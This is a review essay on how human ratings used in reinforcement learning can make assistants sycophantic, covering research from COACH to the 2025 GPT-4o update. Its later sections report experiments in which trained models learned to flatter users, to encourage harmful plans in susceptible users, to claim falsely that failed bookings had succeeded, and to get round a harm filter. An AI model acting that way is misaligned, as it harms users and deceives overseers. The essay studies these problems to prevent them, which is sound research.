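The agents in these experiments treated each key press as a reward to collect, though trainers may have meant it as a comment on what the agent had just done. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, a 2015 paper by Mark Ho and colleagues, compared these two interpretations in two experiments with a virtual animal. People's feedback fitted the comment interpretation better, both for isolated actions and for a learner that changed over time. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later developed the same argument in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) describes an experiment in which the mismatch mattered even on a grid of nine squares. People failed to teach reward-maximising agents to follow a path across the grid because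 the agents often found loops that earned them a net reward.

If people use praise to comment on behavior, their praise may depend on what they expect from the learner. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by asking people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. For two rounds, the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the same route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary.

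People rated the first step of that third round on a scale from −50 to 50. The average was +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. People therefore praised or criticized the same step depending on what the dog had done before, a pattern that a fixed reward for each action cannot produce.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour:

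A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

The advantage of an action a is Q − V, where Q is the total future reward expected if the agent takes a and then behaves as usual, and V is the total expected if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose a dog can take a bad route worth 2, a passable one worth 6 or the best one, worth 10. The passable route has an advantage of +4 for a dog that usually takes the bad route and −4 for one that usually takes the best. Praise should also fade as a good habit forms, because the habit becomes the standard of comparison.

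People's ratings did not match the advantage exactly. A dog that was already doing alright, and had neither improved nor got worse, should have had an advantage of about zero, but people rated it well below zero. They may have been punishing its lack of progress.

The researchers built this interpretation into an algorithm called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It changes the agent according to

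Δθ ∝ feedback × ∇ log π(action | situation),

which has the same form as the RLHF update, except that COACH assumes the person has already compared the action with the learner's usual behaviour.

COACH learned five behaviours on a small wheeled robot, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned only the three simpler ones and tended to forget them. Suppose ten quick presses have taught TAMER to expect a reward of 10 for staying still. A single later press counts as a reward of only 1, which lowers that estimate, so praise can make the robot less likely to stay still. Under COACH, any praise strengthens the behaviour. But one of the researchers did all the training, so the demonstration does not show how well COACH works for ordinary users.

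More recent work mostly keeps this interpretation. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) uses it to train agents from human comparisons without a separate reward model. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to any signal that depends on the learner's current competence.

### Does short-sighted training need a far-sighted rater?

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) apply a similar idea to chat assistants. They measure each action against the best available one instead of the learner's usual behaviour. Suppose two agents each take two steps and lose 1 point per step, but only one moves towards the goal. Both have earned −2, yet most people would prefer the first because of where it has ended up. Earlier work by Knox and others found that comparing actions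 with the best available ones predicts human preferences better than summing rewards does.

If the score that RLHF gives a reply is an ordinary reward, setting γ to 0 between turns ignores the rest of the conversation for no stated reason. If the score is an advantage, the choice makes sense, because the rater has already considered what the reply will lead to and the assistant only has to pick the reply with the highest score. Some researchers favour this division of labour as a safety measure. But it works only as well as the rater can predict, and a paid rater reading advice about quitting a job knows little about the user's savings or prospects.

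The rater also has to imagine what the assistant will do next. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) distinguishes an action's value when ideal behaviour follows it from its value when the agent behaves as it actually does. For example, an opening question about savings might deserve a high score if good advice will follow, but a low one if the assistant usually ignores the answer.

Knox and colleagues also examined what happens if a developer learns an advantage and then adds it up as though it were a reward. If the advantage is learned perfectly, this does no harm, because the best action in every situation scores 0 and anything else scores less. But comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the learned scores may all be too high, which again lets an agent accumulate reward by repeating a loop.

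They ran 1,080 tests on small grid worlds, using simulated preferences. In 75 of them, adding up the scores gave a different result from choosing the highest immediate score. In 73 of those 75, the direction of the difference depended on whether the highest-scoring loop had a positive total, as they had predicted. A loop with a positive total made the agent avoid finishing, which helped only in tasks where it was better never to finish.

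### An inference about conversations

None of these experiments trained a language model over several turns, so applying their results to chat assistants is an inference. Suppose a rater scores each reply by how much better off they expect it to leave the user. The assistant first asks about the user's savings and gets 6, because the rater expects good advice to follow. It then gives the advice and gets another 6. The total is 12, but the user has gained only 6, and an assistant that gave equally good advice immediately would have scored 6. Training on the total counts the same benefit twice and rewards the assistant for asking a question that didn't improve its advice.

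This would not happen if ratings were true advantages over the assistant's usual behaviour. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) prove in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that adding up such advantages does no harm. If the assistant keeps behaving as usual, its later replies are as good as usual on average, so their expected advantages are zero. In the example, the second reply would score about 0 because the rater already expected good advice.

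Real ratings probably contain some of the generosity that Knox and Stone found. If each turn's rating is half a point too high, stretching a conversation from four turns to ten adds three points without helping the user. A reward model's arbitrary zero point has no effect in single-turn training, but over a whole conversation it can similarly add a bonus or a penalty for every extra turn.

An assistant could prolong a conversation by holding back part of an answer or ending every reply with a question. Unlike an agent looping in a maze, it couldn't continue forever, because the user can leave. Developers could remove the extra reward for longer conversations by giving every training conversation the same number of turns, but early replies would still get credit for benefits that later ratings count again. A single score for the finished conversation would avoid both problems, as long as the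 rater didn't prefer longer conversations.

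## Do people's immediate ratings favour replies they later regret?

Training on immediate ratings can only work as well as the ratings do. People may approve of a reply because it agrees with them, or because its drawbacks have not appeared yet. Most studies record only immediate ratings, but a few look for signs of regret or follow people for some weeks.

### Agreement against accuracy

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of replies from data that Anthropic had used to train reward models. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's own views. The researchers used these comparisons to predict which reply the human rater had chosen, and were right 71% of the time. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors,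 but no single feature changed a reply's chances of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

The same researchers compared replies that agreed with a user's false belief with replies that corrected it. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that brown sugar is healthier than white, and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. One reply agreed with the user, one corrected the user in a single sentence without explanation, and one corrected the user and explained why. The agreeing replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a preference model scored highest.

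The preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 rated a reply that agreed with a user's misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing reply 45% of the time. Human raters also mostly chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

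These raters did not hold the misconceptions, and the researchers did not let them look anything up. When they chose the wrong reply, they probably believed it, since it was flattering somebody else. A user who holds the misconception has an extra reason to like the reply, so this experiment may understate how often real users would choose it.

### Half a million ratings of Claude

Claude users can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which also sends the conversation to Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 563,612 of these ratings from October 2024 to November 2025 to find out how users rate conversations that could distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Of all the ratings, 79.8% were positive.

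Anthropic illustrates the three risks with a person deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might distort their beliefs by giving them a false idea of how well they suit other roles. It might distort their values by leading them to weigh job titles above the creative work they really care about. Or it might write a cover letter that misrepresents their motives, and they might send it unchanged. A transcript seldom reveals what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm, which they call disempowerment potential.

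Claude Opus 4.5 read the conversations and graded each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of human labels. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, especially because the analysis of ratings depends on the boundary between mild and moderate.

Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, for all three risks. But the share fell well below average when the transcript showed signs that users had acted on Claude's words or adopted its value judgements in ways that seemed to conflict with their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then returned to write "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Users who had adopted false beliefs, however, still gave a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Some of these users had ended relationships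 or confronted supposed conspirators, and most showed no regret.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that people approve first and regret later. The researchers identified harmful actions partly by looking for expressions of regret. Someone who has just told Claude that they regret taking its advice is likely to click thumbs-down, so the low ratings follow almost automatically from how the researchers chose the cases. The comparison is also between different conversations, so it does not show the same person approving of a reply at first and rejecting it later.

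Harmful cases are also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, the researchers found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken regretted or otherwise misaligned actions in 0.018%. They found no cases of adopted value judgements, so the low ratings for that group probably come from very few conversations. These figures are probably too low, because a user whose plan fails may never return to tell Claude.

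The finding about approval also has problems. The classifier judged the whole conversation up to the rating, so we can't tell which reply earned the thumbs-up. People choose whether to rate, and may do so mainly when a conversation was especially good or bad. Most importantly, no user saw an alternative reply, so the difference in ratings may come from the users rather than the replies. People who ask an assistant to settle a personal question may rate more generously than people who ask it to fix code. The pattern held across subject areas, so the mix of topics is an unlikely explanation, but users can also differ within a subject.

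Sharma, McCain and colleagues also checked whether a subject became more popular in months when its conversations carried more risk. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. With only about 14 monthly points, any two quantities that both rise over the period will show a strong correlation, so this is weak evidence that users prefer risky conversations.

### A preference model with no strong preference

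If users reward risky replies, a reward model trained on human preferences might do the same. Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested this with a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that invited a harmful reply, for example by asking the assistant to confirm a suspicion or make a personal decision. They kept the 360 conversations most likely to produce a harmful reply.

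Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and Opus labelled each reply by whether it supported the distortion. The researchers used best-of-N sampling, which selects the reply that the preference model scores highest out of N. The preference model has no effect when N = 1, and its effect grows with N. The share of harmful replies among those selected would therefore rise with N if the model tended to score them above other replies, and fall if it tended to score them lower.

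The share barely changed. This qualifies the conclusion from the thumbs-up data, because it suggests that a company can collect approving clicks on risky conversations without ending up with a preference model that favours them. Training the model to favour honest and harmless replies may have offset some of the effect of users' approval. However, the model did not protect users either. A judge that always avoided harmful replies could have chosen better ones from the same candidates.

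The prompts were artificial, and Opus sometimes gave different labels to replies with no obvious difference between them. Such random errors would flatten any trend. The published examples also raise doubts about what the labels measure. In one, a user with a report due at five has not eaten by one o'clock and asks the assistant to decide what they should do. The reply labelled harmful tells them to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating first, but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds doable.

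The preference model scored the first reply at 0.84 and the second at −0.14. If these scores work like those of an ordinary reward model, the gap of 0.98 implies a 73% chance that a rater would choose the first. The user would have little obvious reason to regret that choice. Some of the apparent preference for disempowering replies may be a preference for clear answers. The same could be true of the thumbs-up data, since the researchers' definition of risky conversations includes those in which users regularly ask what to do.

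### Advice that takes the user's side

Experiments avoid some of these problems, because researchers can randomly assign people to different replies. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied advice about conflicts with other people. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post. On average, the models approved of the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases.

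The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

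| Participant's answer | First imagined-conflict experiment | Second imagined-conflict experiment | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I would try to repair things | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The reply was of high quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I would come back for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People therefore gave better ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. The effects were smaller in the live chats, which are closest to ordinary use, but in the same direction. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

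In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less and rated its replies lower, but sycophancy changed judgements by a similar amount in both groups.

This is stronger evidence than the Claude ratings that sycophancy itself raises approval. But the researchers measured people's intentions straight after one session, not what later happened to their relationships, so it isn't direct evidence of regret. Whether it is bad that someone doesn't apologise also depends on who was at fault. The Reddit community had condemned the behaviour in the imagined conflicts, but nobody had judged the real ones.

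The design also compares approval with disapproval, without a neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. The differences in ratings could therefore reflect dislike of criticism as much as enjoyment of praise.

### What happens weeks later

Two randomised trials followed people for longer, although neither tested sycophancy as such. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the United Kingdom talk with GPT-4o once for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered further questions two to three weeks later.

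By then, 75.6% of those who had sought advice said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose conversations had also produced some suggestions. Among people with the most serious problems, 62% still followed the advice. People were about as likely to follow advice with large or hard-to-reverse consequences as advice about small matters. Giving the chatbot the participant's personal details raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%.

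The advice conversations temporarily lowered wellbeing, but at the follow-up a few weeks later there was no difference from the control group, who had chatted about hobbies. An immediate rating of how people felt would therefore have favoured the hobby chats. The usual worry about sycophancy is the reverse, that a conversation feels good at first and causes harm afterwards.

The trial cannot show what happens when people follow bad advice, because there was little of it. Luettgau and colleagues found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages, and a filter replaced those before anyone saw them. The advice could also have helped some people and harmed others without this showing in the average. A lack of lasting benefit doesn't imply regret, since someone can be glad of advice that made no measurable difference to their life.

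In the second trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tracked people's preferences over 20 daily sessions. They used steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal activity, to make a chatbot more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. They also varied whether it used personal information and whether the conversations were emotional or political. According to Sharma, McCain and colleagues, this trial also found no clear long-term benefit to psychological or social health. But a chatbot can seek closeness without being sycophantic, so the result doesn't show whether people come to regret flattery.

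### Do raters like agreement, or do they lack information?

A rater might approve of a bad reply because they enjoy hearing it, even though they could know better. Or they might approve because they cannot yet see where it will lead. In simplified form,

rating = pleasure of agreement + benefit the rater expects.

Suppose an assistant encourages a user to quit a job. In March, the user gets 2 points of pleasure from the encouragement and expects a benefit of 1, so they rate the reply 3. They rate a cautious reply 2, because it gives no pleasure but has an expected benefit of 2. By November, the user has run out of savings and values the effect of the encouraging reply at −3. Its rating falls to −1, while the cautious reply's rating stays at 2. The later ratings favour the cautious reply, even if the user enjoys agreement as much as before.

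Collecting the rating later would not help when a user only wants to hear that an old boss was a fool. Agreement gives this user 2 points of pleasure and a candid answer gives none, so the user prefers the agreeing reply in both March and November. The pleasure might fade with time, but someone who values agreement for its own sake has no reason to change their mind.

The clearest sign that people prefer agreement itself is in the older preference data, where replies that matched the user's views did better even after the researchers accounted for truthfulness. However, the effect was small, and the analysis relied on GPT-4 to judge what was truthful. In a further test of the Claude 2 preference model, Sharma, Tong and colleagues placed a request for honest answers at the start of the conversation, and the model picked truthful replies more often. The request added no facts about the misconceptions,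 so the model's earlier mistakes were partly due to the standard it applied. If people behave the same way, asking them a better question could improve their ratings immediately.

Raters make other mistakes because they lack facts that somebody could give them on the spot. The raters in the misconception experiment could not check the claims, and the preference model was much less likely to choose flattery over a correction when the correction gave reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor justifications. People respond to the quality of an argument when they can see it. A search engine or a second opinion would help the raters in the misconception experiment more than an eight-month wait.

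The conflict experiments fit both explanations, taste and missing information. Participants liked approval, but they often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so many seem not to have realised that it was taking their side. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This suggests taste if participants could have thought of that view themselves, and missing information if they relied on the chatbot to raise it. If the other person later stopped calling, a participant might realise what the chatbot had left out, but could still blame the other person for the silence.

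Only the regretted actions in the Claude data are direct evidence of consequences that users could not see at first. A message that seemed right got an angry answer, and the user learned something they could not have known for certain from reading the draft, however carefully. The British trial suggests that such information often exists within weeks, since most people had acted on the advice by then. In these cases, a hindsight rating could improve on an immediate one.

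The users who adopted false beliefs show that time alone may not correct a rating. They had acted on those beliefs, in some cases with serious consequences, and still rated their conversations highly. Someone who quits a job on bad advice will eventually notice that the money has run out, but a person who becomes convinced that colleagues are spying on them may take each later quarrel as further proof and may rate the conversation even higher months later than they did at first.

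## Does training on such ratings make an assistant sycophantic?

Training on ratings that favor agreement does not necessarily make an assistant sycophantic. Raters also like truthful replies, and the preference model that Anthropic tested did not score harmful replies clearly higher or lower. The effect of training depends on how agreeing replies score compared with candid ones, and on how often the model already writes each kind.

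### How a small preference grows in training

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when ordinary RLHF makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. In their analysis, the developer wants high scores from the reward model but subtracts a penalty, of strength τ, for drifting away from the starting model. If training balances the two perfectly, each reply ends up with a probability of

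π_new(reply) ∝ π_start(reply) × e^(r/τ),

where r is the reply's score. High-scoring replies become more likely at the expense of low-scoring ones, and the shift is larger when the penalty is weak.

Suppose a user claims that brown sugar is healthier than white, and the starting model agrees 30% of the time. Every agreeing reply scores 0.5 higher than every correction, and the penalty has a strength of 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5/0.5) = e, or about 2.72. The odds rise from 0.43 to 1.16, so the model now agrees about 54% of the time.

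Raters need not be very biased to produce these scores. A gap of 0.5 means they would choose the agreeing reply over the correction 62% of the time. Agreement also depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. It would rise only to 41% with τ = 1, but would reach 98% with τ = 0.1.

Real replies vary in quality, so Shapira and colleagues also give a general result. Let A be 1 if a reply agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Then

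change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(r/τ)) / E[e^(r/τ)],

where E is the average over the starting model's replies. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when agreeing replies tend to have above-average values of e^(r/τ). In the sugar example the covariance is 0.361 and the average is 1.516, which gives the same rise of 24 percentage points.

When the penalty is strong and training changes the model only slightly, a simpler test is enough. Agreement rises if agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections, and falls if they score lower.

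With a weaker penalty, a few exceptional replies can outweigh the averages. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and 1% score 5. Corrections average only 0.05, so slight training increases agreement. But at τ = 0.5, the average of e^(r/τ) is about 7 for agreeing replies and 221 for corrections, so agreement falls. The reverse can happen if a few agreeing replies score unusually high. A developer who checks only average scores could therefore be wrong about whether training will increase or reduce agreement.

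The result also depends on how often the starting model agrees with users' mistaken beliefs, because training amplifies the agreement already there. If the model agreed with the claim about sugar only 1% of the time, the same training would raise this to just 2.7%.

Repeated training could overcome that protection. Suppose a developer retrains the model on fresh ratings several times, penalising drift only from the latest version each time. If the gap in scores stays the same, the odds that the model agrees multiply by e in every round, and a model that agreed 1% of the time at first would agree 60% of the time after five rounds.

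### Where the gap in scores comes from

The gap between the reward model's mean scores for agreeing replies and for corrections depends on how raters choose between the two when they answer the same prompt. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the probability p that a rater prefers the agreeing reply, convert it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and average the results across pairs. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, this average equals the gap. If it can't, a positive average still implies a positive gap, as long as the average is large enough compared with the reward model's errors.

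Training can make a model agree less even when raters prefer agreement most of the time. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies each beat a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning is about −0.09, so a small amount of training would make the model agree less.

Raters could favour replies that agree with the user, whether the user is a socialist or a conservative. This is the bias that matters, and collecting equal numbers of prompts from both groups would not remove it. The reward model could then learn to reward agreement in general.

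Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because that person is most likely to share the mistake. The newsletter Interconnects made a similar suggestion after the GPT-4o episode. The idea is plausible but untested. If it is right, users' thumbs-up clicks should be more biased than the judgements of paid raters reading someone else's conversation.

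To see how common the gap is, Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models trained on human preferences. Some prompts were factual questions that included a wrong guess from the user. In others, the user challenged the assistant's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. The supportive replies had a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

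The gap also predicted the effect of selecting high-scoring replies. When the researchers applied best-of-N sampling to replies from a different model, agreement rose with N on the prompts where supportive replies had scored higher and fell on the others. This could help explain the flat result for Anthropic's preference model, because opposite effects on different prompts may cancel out in an average. The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

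The figure of 30–40% is only a rough guide to real assistants. The two instructions changed the tone of the replies as well as their content, so a reward model may sometimes have rewarded an encouraging style rather than agreement. Some prompts also contain no real misconception. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue. The largest reward model had about seven billion parameters, and companies often use bigger ones trained on private data.

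### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that would stop training from increasing agreement. On prompts that contain a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the score of every agreeing reply, where

λ = max(0, τ log(m₁/m₀)),

and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/τ) over the starting model's agreeing and correcting replies. In the sugar example λ is 0.5, which cancels the gap exactly and leaves agreement at 30%. Of all the ways to keep agreement from rising, this one changes the result of ordinary training the least.

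The correction preserves any sycophancy the starting model had, so a developer who wanted less than 30% would need a larger penalty. The correction also requires a reliable way to detect agreement. Training could favor replies that the detector misses, such as those that support the user through selective framing without openly agreeing. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

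The developer must also know which beliefs are false. A developer can check a belief about brown sugar, but it is much harder to check a user's belief that quitting a job will make them happier. A penalty on all agreement would punish the assistant for endorsing good plans as well as bad ones.

This derivation holds no matter when the rating behind the score r is made, or whether a user or an AI judge makes it. A later rating therefore helps only if it changes which replies score higher. It would for the user who runs out of savings, but not for the one who wants to hear that an old boss was a fool.

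### Training on simulated thumbs

The formula describes an ideal training process. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained real models on flawed user ratings to see what the models would learn. The researchers mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training.

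The conversations and ratings all came from language models. A model other than the assistant read each conversation from the user's point of view and rated the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They updated the assistant with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples, so it doesn't need pairs of replies to the same prompt. The updated assistant then held new conversations, and the process repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

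The researchers built four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations between them.

| Setting | Turns | Simulated user's situation | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Wants to do something harmful, such as stealing or drinking | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking help | 2 | Wants a ticket, but the booking system always returns an error that the user can't see | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
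| Advice on an action | 2 | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
| Political questions | 1 | Reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The starting model behaved well in most of these settings, although it already agreed with many political opinions and gave some poor advice about risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction considered selling medicine from work to pay for more tickets. The trained assistant called the plan clever and explained how to keep colleagues from noticing. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

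The assistant became extremely sycophantic in both one-turn settings, which are the clearest test of myopic training. In the other two settings, the researchers averaged the ratings over both turns, so the assistant could also raise its average rating by influencing what the user did or felt before the second rating.

Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with conversations of one or two turns. They suspect that their training method worked poorly on longer conversations, so this result is weak evidence about longer horizons.

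### When only a few users reward bad advice

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues considered this especially unrealistic for therapy talk, so they repeated that experiment with a mixture of users. Most rated sound advice higher, while a minority still rewarded encouragement. The assistant could read some background on each user, which described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

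Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. An average over all users would have hidden the problem. Suppose encouragement gains 5 points with a susceptible user and loses 5 with anyone else. Encouraging everyone would lose 4.8 points on average, but an assistant that can tell the two groups apart gains points by encouraging only the 2%. In Shapira and colleagues' terms, agreement can score higher on a few prompts and lower on the rest, and training responds to each prompt separately.

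The assistant could identify susceptible users without a description of them as gullible. In one version, half the users were susceptible, and the only clue was their favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the others. The assistant learned to use this clue faster than it had the descriptions of character. In another version, both groups sent identical first messages, so the assistant had to tell them apart during the conversation. It made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

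Williams and colleagues tested two remedies. Adding examples from standard safety datasets to each round of training had little effect, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In the booking setting, this filter stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The assistant instead learned to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea, which was harder for the filter to detect.

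Ordinary tests also missed much of the change. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on two public sycophancy tests and a toxicity test, and the therapy model trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference. A test that includes no susceptible users is unlikely to show how the assistant treats them. Adding safety data improved some scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

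### How far the simulation resembles real users

The simulated users were highly artificial. The researchers designed them to reward behaviour that safety training discourages, and gave some of them personalities that made them easy to exploit. The booking system failed every time. Real users rate only a few of their conversations, but the simulation rated every one and then picked out the extremes. The experiment therefore shows what training on such ratings can do, but not how many real people would give them.

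Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of users is enough, since the assistant learned to identify the 2%. This is a reasonable defence, but it assumes that the assistant can recognise those users and that they supply enough ratings to affect training. A real developer would use other rewards alongside thumbs ratings, and these might outweigh a rare and harmful pattern. Williams and colleagues tested this only partially, by mixing in safety data.

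Later ratings would probably have helped in the booking setting. A traveller whose ticket doesn't exist will find out at the airport, so a rating given after the trip would penalize the false claim.

The advice setting shows that a short delay before the rating can also make matters worse. When a simulated user took the harmful action, the next part of the conversation described a good experience, and the user then rated the assistant more highly. The rating reflected only the first, pleasant consequence. Someone who follows the assistant's advice to try gambling may be delighted that evening but regret it a year later.

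### The GPT-4o update

The best-known real case is the update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

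The new reward from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks was one of several changes in the update. OpenAI also tried to make better use of more recent data and of memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably amplified the resulting shift.

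Shapira and colleagues derived a condition that shows how this could happen. Suppose a candid reply scores 1 point higher than an agreeing one on the older rewards, but 3 points lower on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the user ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the candid reply still leads by 0.6 points. If the same ratings make up 40%, the agreeing reply leads by 0.6 points and training starts to favour it. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI did not publish the real ones.

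Users' immediate reactions also influenced the decision to release the model. In an A/B test, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and their usage with those for the existing model. The new model did well in this test. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to weigh against the favourable results, and it released the model. The company later called this the wrong decision.

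The A/B test was therefore a poor check on the training. A model that has learned to please users in the moment will tend to do well on a test of whether users are pleased. A longer test might not have helped either if it had counted the same clicks.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to timing. It said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The longer account a few days later put more emphasis on how different rewards were balanced. Both explanations could be right, but the first suggests collecting ratings later, while the second suggests giving less weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

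The episode can't settle which explanation is right, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a comparison in which it removed only the thumbs signal or replaced it with later ratings. It shows that a large developer can release a noticeably more sycophantic model after adding user feedback to its training, despite favourable tests. It is weaker evidence that the feedback alone caused the sycophancy, and weaker still that the feedback had this effect because it was immediate.

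### What OpenAI did next

In its first explanation, OpenAI promised to revise how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, reported that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It did not explain how OpenAI measured usefulness or how much weight the measures had in training.

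According to the same post, OpenAI also pays attention to whether people return to ChatGPT daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back to something useful. This measure covers a longer period, but the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may also come back for approval. A developer that rewarded return visits could therefore still encourage sycophancy.

OpenAI gives more detail about a different remedy in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the models that replaced GPT-4o. The company scored how sycophantic the model's replies were in conversations resembling real use, then added a reward based on those scores to discourage sycophancy in training. This resembles the agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues later derived, although OpenAI aimed to reduce sycophancy and not just to stop it from rising. OpenAI changed what was scored, but the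 card does not describe waiting to find out what happened to the user.

| Model | Sycophancy score on fixed test conversations (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version at the time | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 |

In early tests on real traffic, the fast model gave sycophantic replies to free users 69% less often than GPT-4o did, and to paying users 75% less often. OpenAI did not give the underlying rates, so the 69% fall could be from 10% of replies to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%.

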